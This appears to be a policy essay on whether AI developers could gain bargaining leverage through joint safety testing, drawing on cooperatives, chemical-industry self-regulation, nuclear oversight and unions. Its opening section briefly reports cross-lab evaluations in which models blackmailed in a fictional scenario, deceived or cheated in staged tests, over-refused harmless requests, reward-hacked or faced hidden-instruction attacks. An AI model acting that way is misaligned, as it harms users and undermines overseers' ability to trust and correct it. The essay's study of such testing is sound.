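In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. To make the tests possible, each relaxed some of the safety filters that normally surround its models.

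| Tester | What the test measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether a model gives away a secret password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Whether it answers 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude models, o3 and o4-mini resisted well; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| OpenAI | Whether it invents facts when it cannot search the web | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
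| OpenAI | Whether it deceives or cheats in 13 staged situations, with 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the two companies |
| Anthropic | Whether it helps simulated users do harm, in about 1,250 long conversations | o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped |
| Anthropic | Whether it refuses harmless requests in extreme scenarios | o3 did so in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
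| Anthropic | Whether it resorts to blackmail in a fictional scenario | o3 did so in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |

Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. OpenAI had developed almost all of its staged situations by looking for failures in its own smaller models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Its automatic grader also marked some safe answers as failures, most often Claude's. After checking many of these cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the small gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on the forbidden questions.

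Anthropic had the opposite problem, because it had built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6% of conversations, which Bowman and colleagues attributed almost entirely to their own set-up. They also had to change the blackmail scenario for o3 and o4-mini, so those results cannot be compared with other models' results. They could not use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. Even two leading companies with good reason to be careful did not produce figures that an insurer could safely compare.

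The exercise had some value for the companies. OpenAI got outside confirmation of weaknesses it was already working on, and Anthropic found ways to improve its tests. But the exercise gave them little to bargain with. The models were already available to paying customers, so governments could have tested them without the companies' cooperation, though with the usual filters in place. The companies also published their findings without asking for anything in return.

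Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use would be easier to scale up. That is probably better for safety, but it gives the tests away. Commercial rivalry was another obstacle. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes.

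OpenAI and Anthropic considered a more formal arrangement in 2026. On 15 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with both rivals. A week later, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported a possible pact between the two companies. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the pact would be legally binding, and each company would promise not to keep the other's data.

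Rai noted that the pact was not complete and its terms might change. Neither company appears to have announced a signed deal by early December. The reported terms covered only models already on the market, so even a signed pact would not give the companies control over pre-release access, which governments find hardest to get.

### Why the advantage is hard to keep

If a group publishes its tests, other developers can use them without contributing. The group could keep the tests secret, and in some cases there are good safety reasons to do so. MLCommons hides some of its AILuminate questions so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. The Forum plans to share some material only with trusted recipients because publishing it would help attackers. Those recipients would miss the material if the Forum withdrew it, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether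 the tests are any good.

Another problem is that members with bad results have a reason to resist publication. If a joint body had published Gray Swan's figures on reward hacking, Google would have helped fund results showing that OpenAI did better. It could have left the group, blocked publication or argued that the test was unfair. That argument might have been reasonable, because results depend heavily on what is measured. On another Gray Swan test, which hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best scores, with attacks succeeding about 2% of the time.

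Every member wants some tests included in a shared set and others left out. If the body needs everyone's consent, it will tend to choose tests on which nobody does badly, and these are the least useful to an insurer or a regulator. It could decide by majority vote instead, but then the losing company might leave. This is especially a problem when that company is the strongest member, because any comparison without it would be much less complete.

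Governments with their own testers need the group even less. Meserole cited an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a version of GPT-5.5 broke through a complex simulated network. The institute had built the simulation, so it didn't need a test from the industry. OpenAI said after the 2025 exercise that government institutes and other independent evaluators are particularly useful for developing standard testing tools.

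A company can also hire testers on its own. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see source code, training data and partly trained versions of models. This is much deeper access than Anthropic had in 2025, and OpenAI could grant it without asking any other developer.

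Pre-release access to models is far more valuable in bargaining than the tests themselves, but each developer controls access to its own models. Sharing tests does not give the group control over access unless the members also agree to grant or refuse it together. The Forum's members have made no such commitment in the agreement it describes.

### What would count as a concession

To show that a shared test helped developers bargain, one would need to find a term that officials gave to developers that used the test and refused to similar developers that didn't. A shorter government review for models that passed a Forum test would count, but only if Google could not have got the same reduction by running a good test of its own.

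The Forum's comments on government guidance offer a weaker check. In September 2024 it commented on draft guidance on the misuse of AI models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Someone could compare the draft with later versions and look for changes that the Forum requested but its members did not request separately. Even a close match would show only that the Forum's advice had some effect, since the agency may have found it persuasive.

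The most promising benefit to bargain for is legal protection for sharing information. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when officials might have to publish information that companies had volunteered. Even the strongest member would want a group to obtain this, because a single developer has little use for permission to talk to its rivals. But he was still asking for that guidance in June 2026, more than a year after the members signed their agreement.

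The White House accord of September 2026 is the nearest thing to a joint concession so far. WFAE described it as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now, which developers might want in return for accepting outside audits. But the Forum's members did not act together to reach the accord. Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign, and two of the signatories, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, are not members. The accord also did not require signatories to use a common test. OpenAI cited it when announcing its own agreements with the four evaluators.

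Developers may well get lighter rules by offering their models for testing. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interpreted their cooperation with American and British testers as part of an effort to avoid strict rules. But each company was offering its own models and could have done so without a joint body, so this example doesn't show that sharing tests gives developers more to bargain with.

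There is no public evidence so far that a group has won a concession through shared testing. A better comparison may soon be possible, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If officials then gave those three companies better terms than they gave Microsoft or Amazon, one could at least ask whether shared testing was the reason.

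## What cooperatives and trade associations have achieved

American farmers have sold milk and crops through cooperatives for about a century, and companies in several dangerous industries have set up bodies to check one another's safety. A joint testing body might get its members better terms, make them behave more safely, or both. Economists have measured the effect on terms mainly in farming and the effect on safety mainly in the chemical industry.

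### Bargaining associations and processing cooperatives

A bargaining association negotiates prices and contracts with the canners and other companies that buy its members' crop, and each grower then sells on those terms. A processing cooperative also owns factories, so it can turn its members' milk or fruit into products and sell those itself.

Owning a factory leaves a cooperative better off if talks fail. If bottlers offer a dairy cooperative too little for fresh milk, it can make butter or milk powder instead. A peach growers' association without a factory is left with peaches, which soon rot. *Estimating Market Power of U.S. Dairy Cooperatives in the Fluid Milk Market* (Cakir and Balagtas, 2012) reports that in 2002 American cooperatives sold 83% of the country's farm milk and made 71% of its butter and 85% of its milk powder. In 1997, almost three-quarters of dairy cooperatives only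 bargained, but they handled just a quarter of the milk, according to *Observations on Cooperative Bargaining in U.S. Agricultural Markets* (Hueth and Marcoul, 2002).

Few farmers could afford a butter factory, so they needed cooperatives to get this alternative. A leading AI developer already has a comparable alternative because it can usually release a model without a deal, so joining a group would not improve its position the way a factory improves a dairy farmer's.

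### How much dairy cooperatives raised the price of milk

Cakir and Balagtas estimated how far cooperatives raised the price bottlers pay for milk sold for drinking. They used monthly data from 2000 to 2007 for ten regions where the federal government sets a minimum price. They reasoned that cooperatives without market power would get only the minimum, so they used any amount above it to measure that power. The cooperatives charged almost 9% more than the minimum, or about $1.42 per 100 pounds of milk, which came to $636 million a year. Processors and retailers added about 0.4% through their own market power, too little to distinguish from zero.

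In the model, the price equals the cost multiplied by 1 / (1 − m/e). Here m is an index of market power that runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a monopoly, and e is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. In one version of the estimates for Florida, m was 0.008 and e was about 0.1. The price was therefore 1 / (1 − 0.08) times the cost, or about 9% above it. The cooperatives could raise the price this much with far less market power than a monopolist because bottlers buy almost as much milk at a higher price.

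Cakir and Balagtas's estimate of $636 million may be too high. Cooperatives also provide services to bottlers, and some economists believe that the announced prices include charges for those services. Cakir and Balagtas accept that their estimate would then be an upper limit. They also cite a study of a large cooperative in the 1970s whose premiums fell after the Justice Department ordered it to stop certain practices. The fall suggests that at least some of the premium came from market power, although they consider the study's method weak.

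Federal rules did much to make the gain possible. The minimum price prevents bottlers from driving the price down by buying less. The rules also pool revenue, so farmers get an average price across all uses of milk and have no reason to undercut one another to sell milk for drinking, which pays more. Limits on shipping milk between regions protect local prices. Together, these rules removed much of the incentive to make separate deals. Congress had also partly exempted farm cooperatives from competition law. Cooperatives added the 9% to the minimum price with the help of these rules and the exemption, and nobody knows what they would have gained without them.

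Ahn and Sumner, however, estimated in *Estimation of relative bargaining power in markets for raw milk* that cooperatives had little bargaining power compared with bottlers, and that the price differentials in the federal rules had helped to raise the negotiated price. An earlier study found that Florida's cooperatives were stronger than the processors, though Cakir and Balagtas criticise it for neglecting the effect of those rules. Florida's cooperatives could sell their milk in other markets, while processors faced extra costs if they brought milk in from other states. The balance of power therefore seems to vary with each side's alternatives, as Nash's theory would predict.

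Control of supply also helped. In 1999 the four largest dairy cooperatives had an average market share of 76.5% across 11 American markets, according to Choices, a magazine on farm economics. Between 2003 and 2010 cooperatives also tried to reduce the supply itself by paying farmers to give up their herds. Buyers sued, alleging a conspiracy to raise prices, and the cooperatives settled in 2016 for $52 million.

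AI developers share some of these advantages. Buyers can easily replace one dairy farm but not milk, and the same is partly true of one developer and frontier models. A handful of companies also control most of the supply. However, no public rule guarantees developers a minimum in their negotiations. The nearest equivalent would be a legal limit on how long a government may delay a release, which would protect developers whether or not they bargained together. Developers also have no equivalent of revenue pooling. If Google's model gets through a review before OpenAI's, Google keeps the extra sales, so each company has a strong reason to make its own deal.

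### Why bargaining associations survive in only a few crops

Associations that only bargain have achieved much less on price. Hueth and Marcoul reviewed the research and concluded that these associations have very little direct influence on prices, but stressed that there were few studies.

One reason is that associations control only part of the crop. Fruit and vegetable associations had an average of 310 growers and 60% of their market, according to Iskow and Sexton's *Bargaining Associations in Grower-Processor Markets for Fruits and Vegetables*, so buyers could get much of what they needed from non-members. Associations also struggle to keep their members loyal. Even if an association wins a higher price, members and non-members plant more, new growers enter, and the price falls again.

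Few crops have such associations. A survey published in 1992 identified 29 for processed fruit and vegetables, and a government list from 2001 had only 12, though it may have missed some because reporting was voluntary. Hueth and Marcoul found that most of the crops with associations grow in a small area, often on the Pacific coast, which makes the growers easier to organise. Growers usually sell under contract to one or a few processors and cannot store the crop for long. Most of the associations were also in states with laws that support bargaining. Some of these laws require buyers to negotiate in good faith, and those of Maine and Michigan also provide for binding arbitration.

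Associations survive without raising prices much because they are useful in other ways, such as making contracts more reliable. A processor that finds cheaper fruit may want to abandon a contract, and so may a grower who gets a higher offer. Contracts made through an association can require whoever breaks them to pay the association a penalty. Growers also share the cost of lawyers, whom most need only occasionally.

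Negotiations also spread information. Processors cannot lawfully pool what they know about supply and demand, but each reveals some of it when it bargains with the association, which helps both sides plan. Hueth and Marcoul argue that this benefits growers, consumers and sometimes processors. Yet a processor that can get the information anyway would rather not bargain, so unless the law requires talks, they may never happen, even when everyone would gain from them.

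Iskow and Sexton found that, apart from price, associations most often bargain over quality standards and when and how buyers pay. The California Tomato Growers Association once got a processor to change its contract so that growers could more easily compare its prices with those of other processors. The change probably cost the processor little, but a single grower would have had trouble getting it.

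A testing body can more realistically aim for small practical terms like these than for a big concession. Developers could ask several governments to accept test reports in one format, or to follow common security rules when handling unreleased models. Even Google would save some work, and officials would give up very little.

Frontier developers also resemble fruit growers in some relevant ways. There are few of them, they deal with a small number of governments, and a new model loses value if its release is delayed, because rivals catch up. They also have the same problem with non-members, since SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are outside the Frontier Model Forum and could release models while its members held theirs back. But training a frontier model costs far more than planting tomatoes, so better terms would attract new competitors much more slowly.

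### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies with good safety records. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In the late 1980s the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

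*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes the programme's first decade. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company had to run a waste-reduction programme, for instance, but decided how much waste to cut. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

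Supporters of such programmes expect members to improve without penalties because chief executives don't want to look bad in front of their peers, new values spread through the industry, and companies learn from one another what works. Critics expect bad companies to join to improve their reputation and then do very little.

To test these views, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. In the simpler comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, but they still found no sign that the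 programme had helped.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful to anyone who only compared members' emissions before and after they joined.

Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If those that find it hardest to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a way around this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the whole company less, so its plant in Louisiana becomes more likely to belong to the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. Differences in membership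 that arise this way can therefore reveal the programme's own effect.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme. Emissions at all plants were falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of that decline. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of 7% to 9%, and only in some versions of the calculation. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published paper found an average benefit.

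The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used data on 2,963 plants to study accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66.

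The larger estimate needs some caution. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. Their model implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. This is possible if the companies that joined ran unusually dangerous plants, but that is a large assumption. The result is also statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards.

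Finger and Gamper-Rabindran still have a plausible explanation for why safety might improve when pollution did not. A company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to pay attention, and fewer accidents reduce its insurance and liability costs. The programme encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a company that cut its emissions often got nothing in return.

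A joint body of AI developers will probably be better at preventing harms to its own members, such as model theft, than harms to others. The Forum's members already work together against model copying. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, however, most of the harm falls on others, so each developer has less reason to pay for prevention. Liability law could change this. If the SAFE AI Act passed, for example, developers would gain more from preventing such harm.

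### What outside certification changed

Any effect on accidents seems to have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that only the early members had improved, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

Critics blamed the programme's weaknesses on the lack of outside checks. In 1992 a campaign group called 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. From 2005 the association required all members to get independent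 certification.

That change should have helped if a lack of verification was the main problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after it and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. One likely reason is that the certifiers assessed management practices, so a company with good procedures could pass without reducing its emissions.

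The association's own figures look better. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24% fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process safety events, such as major leaks and fires. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to Responsible Care, and King and Lenox's results show that such a trend can be misleading.

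The White House accord of September 2026 has much in common with Responsible Care. Its signatories agreed to set up controls and hire an auditor, but the accord sets no limit on how often their models may fail a safety test and has no formal means of enforcement. If the auditors check only that the controls exist, the chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect safer models.

Responsible Care doesn't seem to have won its members lighter regulation. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87% of the programme went beyond what the law required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because American regulation had caught up. New laws might have come even faster without the programme.

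### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear plant operators formed a much stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect members' plants.

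In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees describes an extraordinary transformation in how the nuclear industry ran its plants and gives much of the credit to self-regulation. The operators were hostages because an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them. But chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal, so a shared reputation can't fully explain INPO's success.

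INPO's inspections carried more weight because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely had to involve the commission, since a plant manager who knew it could order a shutdown had good reason to fix a problem while only INPO's inspectors knew about it.

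Insurance gave operators another reason to comply. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, so each has a direct financial interest in the others' safety. INPO also rates plants, and a poor rating can raise a plant's premiums. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, says a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO and accepting its inspections. By contrast, a chemical company that left its trade association would have lost the right to use the Responsible Care name but could have continued to make chemicals.

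Electricity companies also faced weaker competition because of government regulation, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a careless rival. It could share what it had learned without giving up much of an advantage.

INPO's effect is hard to measure. Economists could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The commission was also tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had just seen how bad an accident could be. The case for INPO therefore rests on Rees's detailed account of how it worked and on the industry's improvement, which probably had several causes. A joint testing body that included every frontier developer would be just as hard to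 evaluate.

Other industries have seen INPO as a model. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that INPO's chief executive appeared before the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the commission might propose a similar body for the oil industry, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. INPO still works closely with the nuclear regulator, and the two jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the country submitted under an international convention on nuclear safety.

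*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that King reached a similar view. He found that effective self-regulation programmes depend on clear and impartial checks, together with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Responsible Care's results after 2005 suggest that the checks achieve little if companies that perform badly face no consequences.

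AI developers share two of INPO's advantages, since they are few in number and a disaster involving one company's model could bring tough new laws for all. But they compete fiercely, and a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers within weeks. They also have no shared insurance scheme that would make Google pay for an accident at OpenAI. A company can leave the Frontier Model Forum and lose little more than the information that members share.

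The American government's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic showed that it can act as an outside enforcer. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 somewhat resembles INPO's disclosures to the nuclear regulator, but INPO acted for the whole industry after doing its own plant inspection, whereas Amazon is a competitor whose motives Anthropic had reason to doubt. If members fear that rivals will report them, they will probably share less. A joint body could reduce this fear by having its own inspectors and clear rules for when they must go to the government. It would also need a regulator that can judge technical warnings quickly, for which the power to block exports is a crude substitute.

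### The owners who inspected their own boilers

German factory owners had combined inspection with insurance more than a century before INPO. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were uncommon. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). The association became the first TÜV, one of a group of German inspection organisations that now certify products ranging from cars to medical devices.

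Koivula and Tlaie give no accident figures, so their account is better evidence of why owners organise than of how many explosions they prevented. The owners had good reasons to cooperate without a threat from the government. A faulty boiler was likely to destroy its owner's property and kill workers, and an inspection cost far less than an explosion. Because the association also insured boilers, it lost money if its inspectors missed a fault. This gave it a reason to be strict that a body funded only by members' fees does not have.

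A body that both tested and insured AI models would have a similar reason to be strict, but it would be much harder to run. A boiler explosion harms one site, so premiums from many safe boilers can pay for it. A flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, and several developers' models might share the flaw. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that such risks make insurance difficult and argue that strong liability laws are also needed. Boiler inspectors also knew what a dangerous boiler looked like, while AI testers are still unsure how well their results predict harm outside the test.

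Koivula and Tlaie propose a more modest way to make testing independent. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company at 2025 levels. Even the lower figure is close to the size of the Forum's AI Safety Fund. They suggest that the Forum could start the fund and that an independent non-profit should run it.

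The fund is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The four evaluators OpenAI chose also have some reason not to upset their client. An assessor paid by the fund would worry less about losing one developer's business, and the fund would rotate assessors to keep them from becoming too close to any company.

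Pooling the money would not stop a developer from leaving the fund if it disliked the results. INPO's members stay partly because they need insurance, and dairy farmers have few other ways to sell their milk. A developer would have a comparable reason to stay only if a government, an insurer or its largest customers refused to deal with companies that the fund's assessors had not examined.

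## What formal recognition as a bargaining partner adds

A government can also strengthen a group by recognising it. Formal recognition is an official decision, with legal effects, that a body may speak, bargain, test or certify on behalf of others. A government that recognises a group as a bargaining partner might simply protect its right to exist, or might forbid the other side to negotiate with anyone else.

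### Four steps of recognition

| Step | What the other side must do | What it can do without a deal | What members can do without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toleration | Leave members alone when they join | Ignore the group and deal with members one by one | Carry on as before, with no penalty for joining |
| Right to be consulted | Hear the group before deciding | Decide as it likes, after a delay | Carry on as before, with some warning of the decision |
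| Duty to bargain | Negotiate in good faith | Keep existing terms until it has bargained, then usually act alone | Keep existing terms for a while, and refuse to work or sell |
| Exclusive representation | Negotiate only with the group, which also acts for non-members | Manage without all of them | Refuse together, but make no separate deals |

The first two steps barely change what either side gets if they fail to agree. A duty to bargain mainly causes delay, which is most useful to a group that is happy with its present terms.

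Exclusive representation, under which the regulator may deal only with the labs' joint body, changes much more. It prevents labs that are substitutes from making separate deals, which they are otherwise tempted to do. Labs that are complements do better in separate deals, so it would leave them worse off. It also takes away the strongest member's freedom to negotiate for itself.

### How American workers win recognition

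Under the National Labor Relations Act, most American private-sector workers can get the last two steps together. DiNardo and Lee (2004), in *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers*, describe the usual route. Workers contact a union and collect signed cards from colleagues who support it. With cards from 30% of the workers, the union can ask the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, for an election, though most unions seek cards from at least half. The board decides which jobs belong in the bargaining unit, the group the union would represent. The workers then vote by secret ballot. If the union wins a majority, the board certifies it as the only bargaining agent for everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it.

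After formal recognition, the employer must negotiate in good faith and sign any agreement the two sides reach. It may not make certain changes without bargaining first, or bypass the union and deal directly with workers, according to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*. But it doesn't have to agree to anything, and once talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can generally put its last offer into effect.

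An employer may also face little penalty for refusing to bargain, as the NLRB's *Longmont United Hospital* (2026) shows. Nurses at the hospital finished voting in July 2021, and the union won. The hospital refused to bargain so that it could challenge the result, and a court did not order it to negotiate until June 2023. In February 2026 the board ruled two to one that the hospital owed the nurses no compensation for the delay.

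The majority reasoned that an employer can get a court to review a certification only by refusing to bargain, so damages would punish it for appealing. The board also cannot make the two sides agree, and it would have to guess what terms they would have agreed to before it could set damages. The dissenting member replied that delay erodes a union's support and weakens its bargaining position, and that employers currently have no reason to avoid delay.

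### What narrow victories achieved

Unionised workers earn more than similar non-union workers, but recognition may not be the cause, because unions may organise at more profitable companies. DiNardo and Lee addressed this by comparing workplaces where a union barely won its election with those where it barely lost. If nobody can control the exact result of a close secret ballot, the two groups should be alike in everything except recognition.

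The study used two sets of data on union elections held between 1984 and 1999. One covered more than 27,000 elections across all industries, and the other, which included wages, covered 5,608 at manufacturing plants. Recognition led to contracts. Unions that barely won were as likely to get a contract as those that won easily, while those that barely lost had little chance of ever getting one.

Pay hardly changed, however. In the fullest version of the calculation, wages were 1.6% lower where the union had won, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. DiNardo and Lee could rule out a rise of 2% or more during the first seven years. Estimates of the union wage advantage based on surveys of individual workers are usually 15% or more.

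The result would be misleading if employers that defeated a union had raised wages to discourage another attempt to unionize. DiNardo and Lee therefore followed pay at plants where the union lost. They found increases of no more than 2%, which could have been due to chance.

The unions' weak threats may explain why recognition achieved so little. By the 1980s employers had become more willing to replace strikers, and union leaders believed that President Reagan had encouraged this by replacing striking air traffic controllers. A duty to negotiate doesn't make a strike more expensive for the employer. New unions still tended to win grievance procedures and protection for senior workers, which resemble the small practical terms that growers' associations get from canners.

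### Strong unions and disputed votes

DiNardo and Lee warned that their results might not apply to unions with overwhelming support. In *Long-run impacts of unions on firms*, Lee and Mas (2012) matched union elections from 1961 to 1999 with the share prices of the companies involved, and found that companies lost more value where a larger share of workers had voted for the union. On average, unionisation reduced a company's market value by $40,500 per unionised worker, and the full fall took 15 to 18 months to appear. When they compared only narrow wins with narrow losses, the effect was close to zero.

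A union with 90% support can threaten to strike more convincingly, so investors may have expected it to win more. But investors may also have feared strikes or closures, so a fall in a company's value doesn't measure how much its workers gained.

It is also hard to tell how much a strong union gains from recognition and how much it could have won anyway. Researchers can compare unions that got 51% of the vote with unions that got 49%, but any union that gets 90% is recognised, so there is no similar unrecognised union to compare it with. A group of leading AI developers would pose the same problem. If a government recognised the group and then gave it good terms, the members' importance might explain both the recognition and the terms.

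Comparing close votes also has a weakness. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, found evidence that close elections were manipulated in favour of employers when Republicans controlled the NLRB and in favour of unions at other times. Even with a secret ballot, the two sides can dispute who was entitled to vote. At Longmont, officials ruled on challenged ballots and then certified the union based on a second revised count.

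Frandsen (2021), in *The Surprising Impacts of Unionization*, corrected for this problem using records that linked individual workers to their employers. Recognition still had little effect on a given worker's earnings, but payroll and employment fell substantially, and workplaces became less likely to survive. Average earnings also fell, because older and better-paid workers left while younger ones joined or stayed.

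Wang and Young (2024), in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, suggest that an employer may close a unionised plant even if the union has barely raised wages, because some companies can cheaply move the work elsewhere. Their data covered about 27,000 union elections from 1981 to 2005. To avoid relying on disputed close votes, they included every election within 30 percentage points of the 50% line and followed workplaces before and after the vote.

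Five years after a union victory, a workplace was 4 percentage points less likely to have survived than the normal rate of 82%. In manufacturing, the ten-year drop in survival was 12 points at companies with several sites and 3 points at companies with only one. After a union win, a company's other plants in the same industry grew faster for a few years. Wang and Young give the example of Boeing, which moved all production of its 787 from a unionised plant in Washington state to a non-union plant in South Carolina.

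Boeing still had its alternative in South Carolina after the union was certified in Washington. A recognised AI testing body would have the same difficulty with a government that had its own testers, or with an insurer that could get evidence elsewhere. Either could negotiate with the body for months and then do without it. Wang and Young can't rule out that companies closed plants because they correctly expected unions to be expensive, but Nash's theory would predict the difference between companies with one site and those with several.

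### Michigan's experiment with growers

The Michigan Legislature's *Agricultural Marketing and Bargaining Act* (1972) gave growers of perishable fruit and vegetables something close to union recognition. An association can apply for accreditation as the only bargaining agent for everyone who grows a particular crop in a given area. It needs contracts with more than half of the growers, and those growers must produce more than half of the crop, so neither a few big farms nor many small ones can take control by themselves.

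The legislature intended accreditation to bind growers who had never joined the association. They had to accept its contracts and pay it a fee, which processors deducted from what they owed the growers. Processors could not negotiate with these growers separately.

The Act also provides for arbitration. Up to 30 days before the season starts, a processor can decide not to buy any of the crop that year, and the association can decide not to sell to that processor. If neither opts out and they have no agreement when the season begins, the growers must deliver the crop and the processor must accept it while three arbitrators settle the dispute. The arbitrators must choose one side's final offer. Suppose they think 26 cents a pound is fair and the processor has offered 20. The growers win if they ask for 30, which is closer to 26, but lose and get 20 if they ask for 34. Each side therefore has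 a reason to make a moderate offer.

Arbitration changes what happens when talks fail far more than a duty to negotiate does, since growers without a deal get the arbitrators' price instead of being left with a rotting crop. This protection is limited because the processor has the right to sit out the season, which may still be the better choice for a canner that can buy asparagus in another state.

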